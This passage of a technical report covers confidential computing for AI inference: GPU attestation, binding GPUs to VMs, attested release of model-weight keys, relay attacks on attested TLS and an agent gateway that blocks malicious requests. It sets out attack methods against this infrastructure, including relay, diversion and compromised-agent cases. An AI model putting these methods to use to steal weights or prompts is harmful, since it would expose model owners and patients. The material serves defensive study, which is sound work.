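The drop in readable values, from about 8% to 0.02%, measures the effect better than the 99.78% of registers that Gu and colleagues later described as hidden. Their figure slightly overstates the effect, since nearly 12% of locations returned zero in ordinary mode too.

NVIDIA doesn't document what the 1,042 locations do. One is a register that holds the pointer to new memory errors, and exposing it is fairly harmless because such errors are rare. The others may be equally harmless, but outsiders can't confirm that. The scan only read the locations, so it doesn't show which ones the host can change.

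### What a GPU report proves

Each GPU has an identity key, which NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the private key never reaches software, firmware or the host. During start-up the GPU measures its security fuses and derives a second key pair, the attestation key, which signs reports. A verifier can trace it back through five certificates:

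`NVIDIA root → GPU model → provisioner → this GPU's identity key → attestation key`

NVIDIA's patents have SEC2 signing the report, while one of its talks assigns the job to the FSP. Both are inside the GPU's trusted computing base, so the verifier's checks are the same:

1. It replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy.
2. It checks every signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the certificates.
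3. It requests a report and checks the signature. The report holds 64 measurement records and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of approved measurements for those versions and compares them with the report.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU was running approved firmware with approved settings. The settings matter because the host chooses the GPU's mode and could choose NVIDIA's developer mode. That mode looks much like the confidential one but turns on performance counters, which an attacker could use to infer what a program is doing.

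The GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the model or the program that the GPU later runs, so an intruder who takes over the inference server can send the GPU a different program without changing the GPU's measurements. *WarpGuard* (2026) calls joint attestation of what a processor and a GPU execute an "underexplored area". Its prototype for embedded devices records the path that a GPU program takes and links each launch to the place in the processor's code that requested it. The prototype works entirely in software and slows execution moderately.

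The verifier also relies on NVIDIA for almost everything, because NVIDIA makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the approved measurements and usually runs the verification service. Intel (2026) describes its own attestation service, which can check GPU reports without sending them to NVIDIA but still gets the approved measurements and revocation data from NVIDIA. A customer can confirm that the GPU runs NVIDIA's firmware but can't inspect that firmware for flaws.

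A common report format would make it easier to check accelerators from several makers. The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines one for data-centre devices. Every report must contain a nonce, the device's debug state, an identifier for the format, and measurements. Version 1.0 uses ECDSA signatures, with separate profiles for ML-DSA to follow.

### Binding the GPU to the VM

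The model owner's key service must now check two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Both can be genuine and still come from different machines. Suppose a dishonest provider connects the company's VM to a GPU with confidential mode switched off, but sends the key service a report from an approved GPU in another rack. If the key service checked only the two signatures, it would release the weight key. If the VM then sent the weights to the connected GPU, the provider could read them from that GPU's memory.

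An attacker who knows a flaw in a GPU's outdated firmware may be able to get into the protected region, so the verifier has to reject old versions, as it does with processors. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the firmware and driver combinations that NVIDIA supports, and notes that downgrading Hopper systems from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is unsupported.

Software in the VM usually defends against substitution. The processor's report shows that the VM started with approved software, and that software checks the GPU's report before sending the GPU any secrets. It must also check that the GPU that signed the report is the one at the other end of its encrypted session. The key service therefore relies on the processor's report to verify the VM, and on the VM to verify the GPU.

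This fails if an attacker takes over the VM or forges the processor's report with a stolen attestation key. The GPU's report gives little protection in either case. According to the news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports aren't bound to a particular VM, so an attacker can present a report from his own GPU. *Proof of Cloud* describes a similar mix-and-match attack on processor and TPM evidence.

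Intel's attestation service accepts the processor's and GPU's reports in one request. It verifies the processor's report, normally sends the GPU's to NVIDIA, and returns both results in one signed document. A fresh nonce in each report shows that neither is old, but the signed document doesn't show that the VM is using that GPU.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) ties the reports together more closely. The VM puts the GPU's report and details of the machine into the user-data field of its own TDX quote, presumably as a hash, since the field holds only 64 bytes. Swapping in another GPU's report would then invalidate the quote. The quote still can't show that the VM checked which GPU it was connected to, so the verifier must know from the VM's measurements that its software performs this check.

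A draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA staff, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), lets the verifier include a field in the result to report whether all the components are provably bound together ("true", "false" or "unknown"). The key service should release secrets only if every component is bound and trusted. The result also includes a temporary public key for delivering those secrets to the VM.

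The draft defines this format for Microsoft's Azure cloud and leaves the method of proving the binding to the verifier. It also assumes that the VM's GPUs never change after deployment. If the provider could plug in another GPU while the VM was running, the earlier result would not cover the new GPU, so the system must block such changes.

### Models that need several GPUs

Large models don't fit in one GPU's memory, so they are split across several GPUs that constantly exchange data. In NVIDIA's servers, this data travels over NVLink, a fast direct connection, and through switches. NVIDIA's first confidential computing software allowed only one GPU per VM.

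For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one VM. Its attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. The GPUs still encrypt the data they exchange with the processor, but not the data they exchange with each other. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, confirms that a physical attacker could read data on NVLink, and calls this an explicit tradeoff between performance and security. It argues that the attack would be difficult because it would require a rare analyser, would probably involve modifying the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. These obstacles are less reassuring against the well-funded attackers that the draft SL5 standard considers.

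Blackwell GPUs have hardware that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Software support came after the chips. In August 2025, NVIDIA's release notes (2025) listed the confidential mode for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, only in single-GPU use. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer later reported eight B200s working with full NVLink encryption under driver version 590. NVIDIA now supports it on up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on H100s, so they did not test this encryption.

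In one proposed design for confidential transfers between GPUs, each pair of GPUs would share keys, which makes 28 pairs in an eight-GPU server. The sender would encrypt the data and leave it in the small unprotected part of its memory. The receiver would then copy the encrypted data and decrypt it into its own protected region.

The attestation format from Kostal and colleagues still assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over NVLink, so that secrets released to a GPU stay on that GPU. Splitting a model across eight GPUs in the usual way would violate that assumption.

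### Giving the GPU direct access to the VM

Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through them. Programmers also have to decide which data to protect, and they can leave some of it unprotected, as with the exposed queue labels.

Newer hardware is meant to replace them with two standards. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts the PCIe connection in hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls how a device joins a confidential VM:

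1. A trusted component on the processor side, such as Intel's TDX Module, authenticates the GPU over SPDM and collects its measurements.
2. The VM examines this evidence and decides whether to accept the GPU.
3. The GPU can then read and write the VM's private memory directly, over the encrypted connection. The processor's hardware blocks devices that the VM hasn't accepted.

Direct access would also let the driver keep its command queues in private memory, where the host couldn't read them. But it requires the VM to trust the GPU more. A GPU with malicious firmware can already steal the data the VM sends it through bounce buffers. With direct access, it might also read keys and other data the VM never meant to send. GPU attestation becomes more important in this case, because it also protects the VM's own memory.

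The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the new standards, and so must the software. With NVIDIA's driver version 590, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still used bounce buffers. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication, and more is planned.

### An accelerator that doesn't need a trusted processor

In NVIDIA's design, the GPU's security depends on the confidential VM, because the driver and CUDA control what the GPU does. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of extensions to a Graphcore AI chip that make the whole chip one trusted execution environment. ITX doesn't require the host's processor to have any confidential computing features.

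ITX gives one workload the entire chip until it finishes, so no other customer's program can run alongside it and spy on it through shared hardware. NVIDIA's confidential modes also assign whole GPUs to a single VM. The two differ more in who controls the computation. Graphcore's compiler fixes in advance what each core does and when and where data moves, so the compiled program defines the whole computation and the host can't redirect it halfway through.

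A separate security chip on the board holds the device's secret and acts as the root of trust. It signs a report covering both the accelerator and the task, which data owners can check before they send their decryption keys. NVIDIA's report covers the GPU's firmware and settings but not the task it will run. Code and data stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, where hardware decrypts them at the full speed of the PCIe connection.

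Vaswani and colleagues built ITX into real chips and tested it on a development board with standard training tasks. ITX slowed training by less than 5%, and training with it was up to 17 times faster than on AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They didn't test it with a chatbot or another service that answers users' requests.

The prototype also left the link between the security chip and the accelerator, and the links between accelerators, open to physical attack. Vaswani and colleagues propose moving the root of trust onto the accelerator itself and encrypting the other links. A large language model would need this because each chip has only about 900 MB of its own memory, so the model would have to run across many chips or keep loading encrypted weights from outside.

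## Releasing model and user keys only to attested software

A confidential VM with an attested GPU can hold model weights, but it must start without the key that decrypts them, because its image is unencrypted. The model owner therefore keeps the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage and the key in a key management service (KMS), which controls who may use it. In attested key release, the KMS gives a VM the key only after the VM's evidence satisfies a policy.

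### Unlocking the weights, message by message

Owners commonly encrypt the weights with a **data key**, then encrypt ("wrap") the data key with a second key that stays in the KMS, called the **key-encryption key**:

`stored weights = Encrypt(data key, weights)`

`wrapped key = Encrypt(key-encryption key, data key)`

The wrapped key is useless without the KMS, so the owner can store it next to the weights. The KMS handles only short keys, not the weights. To replace the key-encryption key, the owner has to re-encrypt the data key but not the weights.

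Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for the release, and NVIDIA requires a fresh nonce from the verifier. Together they give roughly this exchange for the hospital's rented machine:

1. The host starts the VM and copies the encrypted weights and the wrapped key into it.
2. The VM generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory.
3. The VM connects to the KMS over TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic. The KMS sends a nonce.
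4. The VM obtains signed evidence that includes a hash of the nonce and its temporary public key. It sends the KMS the evidence, the public key and the wrapped key.
5. The KMS checks the signature and certificates, recomputes the hash, and compares the measurements with its policy.
6. If everything matches, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
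7. The VM recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over their encrypted connection.

TLS already encrypts the reply in step 6, but the connection might end at a dishonest host's machine. The second encryption ensures that only the VM described in the attestation evidence can decrypt the data key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a good KMS never reveals the keys it holds, so a thief can't copy a key and needs permission under the KMS's policy to use it. This applies to the key-encryption key, but the data key leaves the KMS in step 6, and its safety then depends on the VM.

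### Three places to run the KMS

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key management service (KMS), in the model owner's account. Some of these services can already check an enclave's attestation evidence, but the requirement is then only a setting that an administrator can change.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who steals the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. He finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key protects them. He then edits the key's policy to give himself permission and has the KMS decrypt the weights, without having to attack the TEE or forge any evidence.

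The owner could instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps with a different provider. The stolen cloud account would then give no control over the policy, although an attacker who took over the new machine could still change it. The owner would also have to secure a connection across the internet, protect the keys and write software that checks evidence correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the last two may be difficult.

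The third option is to run the KMS inside the TEE that runs the model. The key can then originate there and never leave, as RAND requires at SL4 and above. But the TEE loses its memory when it restarts, so unless it has persistent storage or can recompute a secret, one TEE must stay running to preserve the key. AMD's SEV-SNP processors can derive such a secret, but it is normally tied to one chip, so a service with many servers would need a way to share the weight key between them.

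In another arrangement, described in Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, the KMS runs in its own confidential VM. An intruder in the inference server could steal the data key from that server's memory, but would still be outside the VM that holds the other keys.

None of these arrangements protects an unencrypted copy of the weights left on the training servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying that copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready, or training the model inside a TEE.

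For especially risky models, they also suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights. An attacker with stolen permissions could then use them only while the KMS is online. This would suit a model that runs for weeks on a fixed set of machines, but a service that adds servers whenever demand rises would have to keep its KMS online much of the time.

Whichever option the owner chooses, the KMS should log every key release so the owner can notice any that don't match a server startup. NVIDIA adds that the logs must not contain keys, weights, prompts or responses.

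### Separate keys for models, customers and sessions

The company can limit the damage from a stolen key by using different keys for different purposes:

| Key | What a thief can open with it | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| Data key for one model | Any copy of the weights encrypted with that key | Other models and all customers' data |
| Storage key for one customer | That customer's saved prompts, outputs and documents | Other customers' saved data and the weights |
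| Session keys for one connection | Recorded traffic from that connection | Earlier and later connections |

These keys protect data in storage or on the network, but they don't separate data that one program is processing in memory. If the same inference server handles prompts from the hospital and a bank, an intruder in that server can read both. To prevent this, the company would have to give each customer a separate VM, which would mean loading the model more than once.

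The KMS must also distinguish between programs that present the same evidence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general-purpose loader that can run many models. The loader's measurement is the same whichever model it is about to load, so a KMS that checked only the measurement could release the key for a more valuable model to a server meant for a less valuable one.

Confidential AI had a similar problem with its version of Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. The hardware evidence covers a whole VM, so two pods in the same VM have the same launch measurement. If the KMS relied on that measurement alone, either pod could obtain the other's secrets. Kubernetes normally identifies each pod to a key service, but its control software is outside the trusted part of the system and could supply false identities. The company therefore had to establish each pod's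 identity another way.

In Confidential AI's example, a model developer licenses its weights to a customer that runs them on its own infrastructure. The policy specifies the exact container image and the arguments that start it. A pod with a different image, or the same image with different arguments, can get the encrypted weights but not the key to decrypt them. The arguments matter because they can change what an approved program does, for example by making it load a different file.

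### Where the encryption of prompts ends

An encrypted connection may not hide a hospital's prompts from the cloud provider. In one of the two arrangements Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the connection ends at the provider's front-end server, which decrypts the prompts and passes them to the TEE. This protects the prompts from eavesdroppers on the internet and can keep them from the model owner, but the provider can read any patient records they contain. The model weights can remain confidential because they have a separate key.

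With end-to-end encryption, only the TEE can decrypt the prompts. The hospital's software checks the VM's evidence, then encrypts the prompts with the public key in that evidence. Alternatively, the hospital encrypts its data under a KMS key that the policy lets only the approved VM use.

End-to-end encryption can still work when a gateway sits between customers and the VMs. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service does this with two layers of encryption. The gateway removes the outer layer and forwards the inner message, which only the VM can decrypt.

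The hospital needs software that can check evidence, and it must trust the supplier of that software. It must also know which measurements to accept.

### What the release policy should accept

A measurement is of little use to the hospital unless it can connect the hash to code that somebody has examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend making the TEE's source code available to everyone whose secrets it handles. With a **reproducible build**, anyone can compile that code into an identical file and compare its hash with the one in the evidence. Without this check, whoever compiles the program could add a hidden way to extract the weights or prompts. Public logs of approved software can help customers check that they all receive the same version.

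The policy can list exact measurements, or it can accept any release signed with a particular key. An exact list gives the owner tight control but needs a new entry with every update. Accepting signed releases is more convenient, but anyone who steals the signing key can approve their own software.

Old releases also keep their valid signatures. Suppose version 7 of the inference server has a bug that lets an attacker read its memory, and version 8 fixes it. The host chooses which image to start, so a dishonest provider could start version 7, obtain the weight key with genuine evidence and then exploit the bug. To prevent this, a policy based on signatures must also set a minimum version. If the policy instead lists exact measurements, the company has to delete version 7's measurement from the list. Either kind of policy also needs minimum versions for the processor's and GPU's firmware.

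Revoking version 7 stops the KMS from releasing more keys to it, but servers already running version 7 still have the data key, so the company must shut them down. If it suspects that someone stole the data key, it must also re-encrypt the weights with a new key, though the thief could still decrypt any old copy they had saved.

If the KMS runs in a TEE and keeps its policy on the host's disk, the host could restore an old copy of the policy that still approves version 7. Encrypting the policy doesn't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine. The KMS can recognise the newest copy only if it has a record that the host can't reset, such as a counter in separate hardware.

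NVIDIA requires the system to "fail closed", meaning that it refuses to release the key if the evidence, reference values, policy or supporting certificates don't match. Software has failed to do this in practice. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list two examples from August 2026:

- Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, could accept AMD evidence in which the user-data field was empty or missing. That field is supposed to tie the evidence to a particular connection.
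- Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, generated policies that didn't detect every substituted software image.

Both flaws received severity scores of at least 9 out of 10. Refusing to release keys in every doubtful case also makes the service less reliable, since a server that restarts while a certificate service is down may be unable to load its model. Storing certificates and revocation lists locally reduces this problem, but the KMS may then be late to detect a revocation.

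### Tying evidence to an encrypted connection

Before sending a secret over TLS, the hospital needs to know that it is connected to the machine described in the evidence. In TLS 1.3, the client and server choose new secret numbers, *x* and *y*, for each connection and exchange the public values *gˣ* and *gʸ*. Each combines its own secret number with the other's public value to compute the shared secret *gˣʸ*. An eavesdropper who sees only the public values can't compute this secret. The client and server derive the session keys from it and the messages they have exchanged.

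The server also signs the exchange with a long-term private key that matches its certificate. The signature shows the client whose server it has reached but not what software the server runs. **Attested TLS** adds evidence about the software.

Some versions of attested TLS remove the check on whose server the client has reached. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed two of them, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft IETF standard. Both send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate, so a client can confirm that it has reached approved software in a TEE, but not that the TEE belongs to the company it meant to contact.

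This allows a **diversion attack**, in which someone on the network redirects the hospital's connection to another machine running the same approved software. Sardar told an IETF mailing list that server authentication fails even if the attestation is perfect. An attacker who has compromised one TEE anywhere in the world can divert connections to it and read what clients send.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diverting a connection is dangerous only when the connection reaches a machine that someone can physically attack. It proposes adding proof of which organisation owns the machine. A client could also require both the ordinary certificate check and the attestation evidence, so that an attacker would need the company's certificate key too.

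### Seven bindings that fail against a relay

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) later analysed a version of attested TLS in which diversion was already fixed. They looked for **relay attacks**, in which the client connects to the attacker's machine, but the attacker obtains the evidence from a genuine one. The client receives valid evidence and sends its secrets to the attacker.

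They studied designs that exchange evidence during the TLS handshake, the opening messages that set up a connection. These designs put a value into the evidence to bind it to the connection. The analysis covered four such values:

- a random number that the client sends as part of TLS;
- a separate nonce that the client sends for attestation;
- the "early exporter", a value calculated from the client's opening message;
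- the server's public key.

It also covered three combinations: the attestation nonce with the early exporter, with the server's public key, and with both. All seven bindings failed.

When the evidence contains only one of the client's random numbers, the attacker can forward the hospital's number to a genuine confidential VM and pass the VM's evidence back.

Including the server's public key prevents this version, because the attacker lacks the private key he needs to complete the handshake. In the second attack, he has stolen that private key and uses it to sign his own connection to the hospital. He then asks the genuine VM for evidence containing the hospital's nonce. The evidence includes the same public key, so the hospital's checks pass.

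The early exporter adds little protection because it doesn't depend on a secret that the client and server share. Evidence bound to the shared secret *gˣʸ* would differ for each connection, so the attacker couldn't reuse evidence from the VM's connection in his own. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026) reports that none of the seven bindings even linked the evidence to this secret.

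The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They did not publish code for exploiting real services, but they report that other IETF participants reproduced the results and some built a working demonstration. The security company Trail of Bits had earlier reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack. According to Sardar, that review did not use formal methods such as ProVerif.

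### How much the attack depends on a stolen key

NIST's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, states that the attacker must first extract the server's temporary TLS private key. The attacker might do this through physical access or by exploiting processor leaks such as timing differences. The record covers only Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2.

This requirement explains some of the disagreement about the finding. *TEE Anchor* counts a design as robust if its evidence includes the server's certificate. That is true as long as the private key stays secret. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, accepts the finding but argues that the fault is in how some products bind evidence to a connection, not in confidential computing hardware. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative design that checks evidence before supplying secrets.

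Sardar and colleagues respond that keys can also leak through software bugs or poor random numbers. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The researchers don't show that this flaw exposed a key in any attested TLS product.

An attacker who can read a TLS key from a VM's memory may also be able to read the prompts there. But a brief leak may be enough to expose the key, and the attacker can then impersonate the service from another machine until the key changes. Key release carries the same risk, because an attacker who steals the VM's temporary private key and obtains the KMS's encrypted reply can recover the weight key.

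The vulnerability has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar and colleagues compare this with lower scores for several hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. Two of the hardware attacks they list, wiretap.fail and TEE.fail, have no score, so the comparison doesn't show that those two are less serious.

### Which products were affected and how they changed

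The researchers first notified a vendor in October 2025. By September 2026, several projects had changed or withdrawn their designs:

| Product | Value in the evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Nonce and server's public key | Acknowledged the attack and changed the design in version 0.9.0 |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Nonce and server's public key | Published an advisory in July, but Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable in September |
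| Meta's Private Processing | Client's TLS random number, later a nonce and the server's public key | Sardar and colleagues still considered it vulnerable in September |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's demonstration code | Nonce and server's public key | Archived in July |
| Privasys | A challenge not bound to the TLS session | Moved attestation to after the handshake in September |

Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* was the company's first response. Oina and Miladinovic, in *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, then described its fix. The client and server first complete the TLS handshake. The client sends a nonce, and the VM puts this value in its evidence:

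`binding = Hash(public key ‖ Exporter(label, nonce))`

The exporter is a function that both sides compute from their session's secrets. The attacker has one session with the hospital and another with the genuine VM, so the function gives a different result for each. The VM's evidence therefore fails the hospital's check, even if the attacker has the VM's private key. The fix doesn't help if an intruder controls the VM's kernel, because the intruder can request evidence for the attacker's session too.

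Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, also recommends attesting after the handshake because a long connection needs fresh evidence from time to time, which evidence from the handshake can't provide. The client must still hold back its secrets until the first check succeeds. The main advantage of attesting during the handshake is saving a round trip between the two machines. In a preliminary test by Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems, however, setting up a connection and producing evidence took about 140 milliseconds on SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel's TDX, while a basic network connection within the same cluster took under 2 milliseconds.

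By September 2026, the IETF had not settled whether attestation should take place during or after the TLS handshake. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for attestation after the handshake. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for attestation during the handshake, with an option to attest again later. Four of the five people who wrote the second proposal also worked on the first. Sardar and colleagues argue that the binding in the second proposal still lacks a shared secret and doesn't stop relays. They accept that attesting again later might stop them, but in that case they see no reason to attest during the handshake as well.

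Gu, Chen and colleagues built a version called TLSLatch that works with existing applications and TLS software. Its evidence covers the server's public value *gʸ*, which is new for each connection. TLSLatch blocks the client's outgoing data until the evidence passes verification, and it keeps the ordinary certificate check. The team tested it with a confidential VM on a Hygon processor and clients running Linux, Windows and macOS.

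They also identify an attack that doesn't require copying any key from the genuine VM. An attacker with the company's certificate key can receive the hospital's prompts in his own TEE, provided that TEE satisfies the policy. If he can read the TEE's memory, for example by physically attacking a machine he owns, he can read the prompts, forward them to the real service and return its answers, so the hospital notices nothing. To block this, the policy must restrict which machines it accepts as well as which software they run.

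## What an attacker gains from each compromised layer

Suppose the company in the hospital example combines the protections described so far. It runs the inference server and the database tool in separate confidential VMs, gives each its own keys, turns on the GPU's confidential mode, and keeps its KMS on a separate machine. An intruder may still break into any of these parts, and the damage depends on which one.

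### Seven break-ins

The table below is based on how the parts of this example operate, not on a test of a real system. Each row assumes that the attacker controls only the part named in that row.

| Compromised part | Secrets he can read | False evidence he can present | How long his access lasts | What restores safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool process | The database password and the records that pass through the tool | Reports on the tool's VM, if the kernel lets the process request them | Until the process ends, but the password works until someone changes it | Fix the bug, restart the tool, change the password |
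| Inference server | The weights, and all current prompts and outputs | Reports on the server's VM, if the kernel lets the server request them | Until the server restarts, but he keeps any weights he copied | Fix the bug, revoke the old version, restart. Nothing recovers copied weights |
| Guest kernel under the inference server | Everything in that VM, including its GPU session keys | Reports with the approved launch measurement and his own public key | Until the VM restarts from a clean image, but stolen keys work until someone replaces them | Install a fixed kernel, revoke the old one, replace every key the VM held |
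| Hypervisor | Timing, message sizes and encrypted files. Without confidential VMs, everything in every VM | None for a confidential VM, though he can start an old approved version | Until the provider reinstalls the host, or longer if he also changed the firmware | Reinstall the host and check its firmware |
| GPU firmware | Weights, prompts and outputs in the GPU's memory | Possibly reports showing approved firmware, if he broke in after the GPU measured it | Usually until the GPU resets | Install fixed firmware, reject the old version. Nothing recovers copied weights |
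| Host boot firmware | Its own DICE secret and those of the host layers above it. Without confidential VMs, everything on the machine | False TPM measurements, and valid DICE certificates for host software above it | Possibly through a reinstallation of the operating system | Rewrite the firmware from a trusted copy, reject the old version |
| KMS | Every key that it holds or can unwrap | No hardware reports, but he can release keys without asking for any | Until the owner removes him, but copied keys still open old files | Rebuild the KMS, replace its keys, re-encrypt the data |

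An intruder inside a VM doesn't need to forge a report, because a genuine one still shows the approved launch measurement.

### Above and below the break

In a DICE chain, one-way derivation protects the secrets of the layers below the compromised one. An intruder in the kernel would need a second bug, in the bootloader or the hardware, to get the bootloader's secret.

The owner has to presume that everything above the compromised layer is compromised too. An intruder who controls the kernel may not have copied the weights, but he can delete the logs that would show whether he did.

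"Above" here means anything that depends on the compromised layer for its security. A confidential VM runs on top of the hypervisor but relies on the processor's security firmware, not the hypervisor, for secrecy. An attacker who controlled that firmware could read the VM's memory and forge its attestation reports.

The KMS is outside the stack, and one break-in there can expose the keys to every model. The attacker still needs the encrypted files, which the company can make harder to get by keeping them under a different administrator account from the one that runs the KMS.

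### One shared key or several

Now suppose the company had used one key for the weights, the saved customer data and the database password. Assume the attacker can obtain the encrypted files, which the host stores. The choice of keys changes what he can decrypt in three of the seven cases:

| Compromised part | With one shared key | With separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Tool process | Weights, saved customer data, database password | Database password |
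| Inference server | Weights, saved customer data, database password | Weights, and any customer data whose key the server holds |
| Guest kernel under the inference server | Weights, saved customer data, database password | Whatever that VM has keys for, but not the database password |

In the other four cases, separate keys make little difference. The GPU receives the weights already decrypted, so its firmware never needs the key to the stored copy. The KMS has all the keys, however many there are. The hypervisor and the host's firmware can read all the keys unless the VMs are confidential, in which case they can read none.

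An attacker gains the most by compromising the tool process, which is also the part most exposed to outside text. The company has to rely on memory isolation for the lower layers.

### Weights that the server has to read

No arrangement of keys can hide the weights from the program that runs the model, because the program needs them unencrypted. Even if the company encrypted each part of the model with a different key, the server would need all the keys in turn. An accelerator like Graphcore's ITX could keep the weights encrypted until they reach the chip, but the program on the chip would still have access to them.

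The company can make the program that holds the weights smaller. An inference server typically accepts network connections, checks requests, splits text into tokens and runs the model. Only the last job needs the weights. If the company moves the others to a separate VM, a bug in the code that checks requests exposes prompts but not weights. The program that holds the weights then receives only lists of token numbers. An attacker could still send it any list, but would have less room to exploit a bug.

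If the company gives each model its own key and its own servers, an intruder in one server gets only one model.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen copy elsewhere. Instead of a permanent password, the hospital's database could give the tool a credential that opens one patient's record and expires after five minutes.

A breach at NVIDIA's cloud service Brev shows why key expiry matters. According to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*, investigators found 16 days of unauthorised activity that may have exposed keys to customers' VMs, but no evidence that anyone misused them. An attacker who copied a permanent key on the first day could have used it throughout that period, whereas a one-hour expiry would have limited its use to an hour at most.

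Credential expiry doesn't help while the intruder is still inside the tool, because he can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. The company would also have to restart the tool often from a clean image and check its attestation evidence before issuing each new credential.

### Separate identities for agents, tools and memory

An AI agent carries out a task over several steps, and may call tools, save notes and pass work to other agents. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, divides an agent's work into five functions: perception (taking in text and data), planning, memory, action and coordination (dealing with other agents).

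Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to check a new prescription. The agent reads the patient's record through the database tool, looks up earlier notes in a memory store, and asks a pharmacy's agent about drug interactions. If all of these used one identity, an intruder in any of them could act as any other. The hospital could separate them like this:

- The planning program decides what to request but holds no passwords. A gateway checks each request and adds the password only after approving it.
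- The database tool can read records but can't open the memory store.
- The memory store has the key to saved notes but no access to the database.
- The pharmacy's agent signs its answers with its own key, so it can't pose as the hospital's agent.

An attacker who takes over the pharmacy's agent can send dangerous advice under its valid key, because a signature identifies the sender of a message but doesn't verify its content. The memory store should therefore record the source of every note, so that the hospital can find and delete the pharmacy's notes after such an attack.

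Longer chains of agents are harder to check. The hospital's agent can examine the pharmacy agent's evidence, but the pharmacy's agent may consult a third agent whose evidence the hospital never receives. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that much of the research concerns single calls to a model, and that its results apply only partly to memory, tools and coordination. They conclude that several of the hardware mechanisms seem mature enough for targeted use, but that no widely established framework yet combines them to protect a whole agent system.

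### What each check added in a test

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, built a gateway of this kind and measured what each of its checks contributed. The agent can only propose an action, and the gateway carries it out if

`A and P and V and (R ≤ 75)`

The four terms are:

- **A**: the request's credential has a valid signature.
- **P**: the request follows four fixed rules. The requester's role permits the tool, only administrators see restricted data, the data belongs to the requester's own organisation, and a request passed on by another party has a high enough trust score.
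- **V**: the program that would perform the action has a valid attestation report.
- **R**: a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on how suspicious the prompt looks.

The team generated 2,000 artificial requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that the gateway should allow. The rest were harmless but broke a rule.

| Checks in use | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests refused |
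|---|---|---|
| Roles and restricted data | 737 (67.4%) | 0 |
| The same, plus matching organisation | 790 (72.3%) | 0 |
| All four rules and the risk score | 815 (74.6%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| The same, plus signatures, attestation or both | 823 (75.3%) | 26 (4.7%) |

The cryptographic checks stopped only eight more attacks, but this number is a poor measure of their value. Only 101 of the attacks involved a compromised credential, and the rules had already stopped 93 of those. The other eight had a permitted role, tool and organisation, so only a cryptographic check could distinguish them from legitimate requests.

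In this test, every bad credential came with a tampered program, so either check alone caught all eight. Ali and colleagues then generated the two faults independently. Across ten sets of requests, 92 such attacks passed the rules. Signatures alone stopped 61, attestation alone 58, and the two together all 92. This supports keeping a user's identity separate from a program's, although the result largely follows from how they constructed the attacks.

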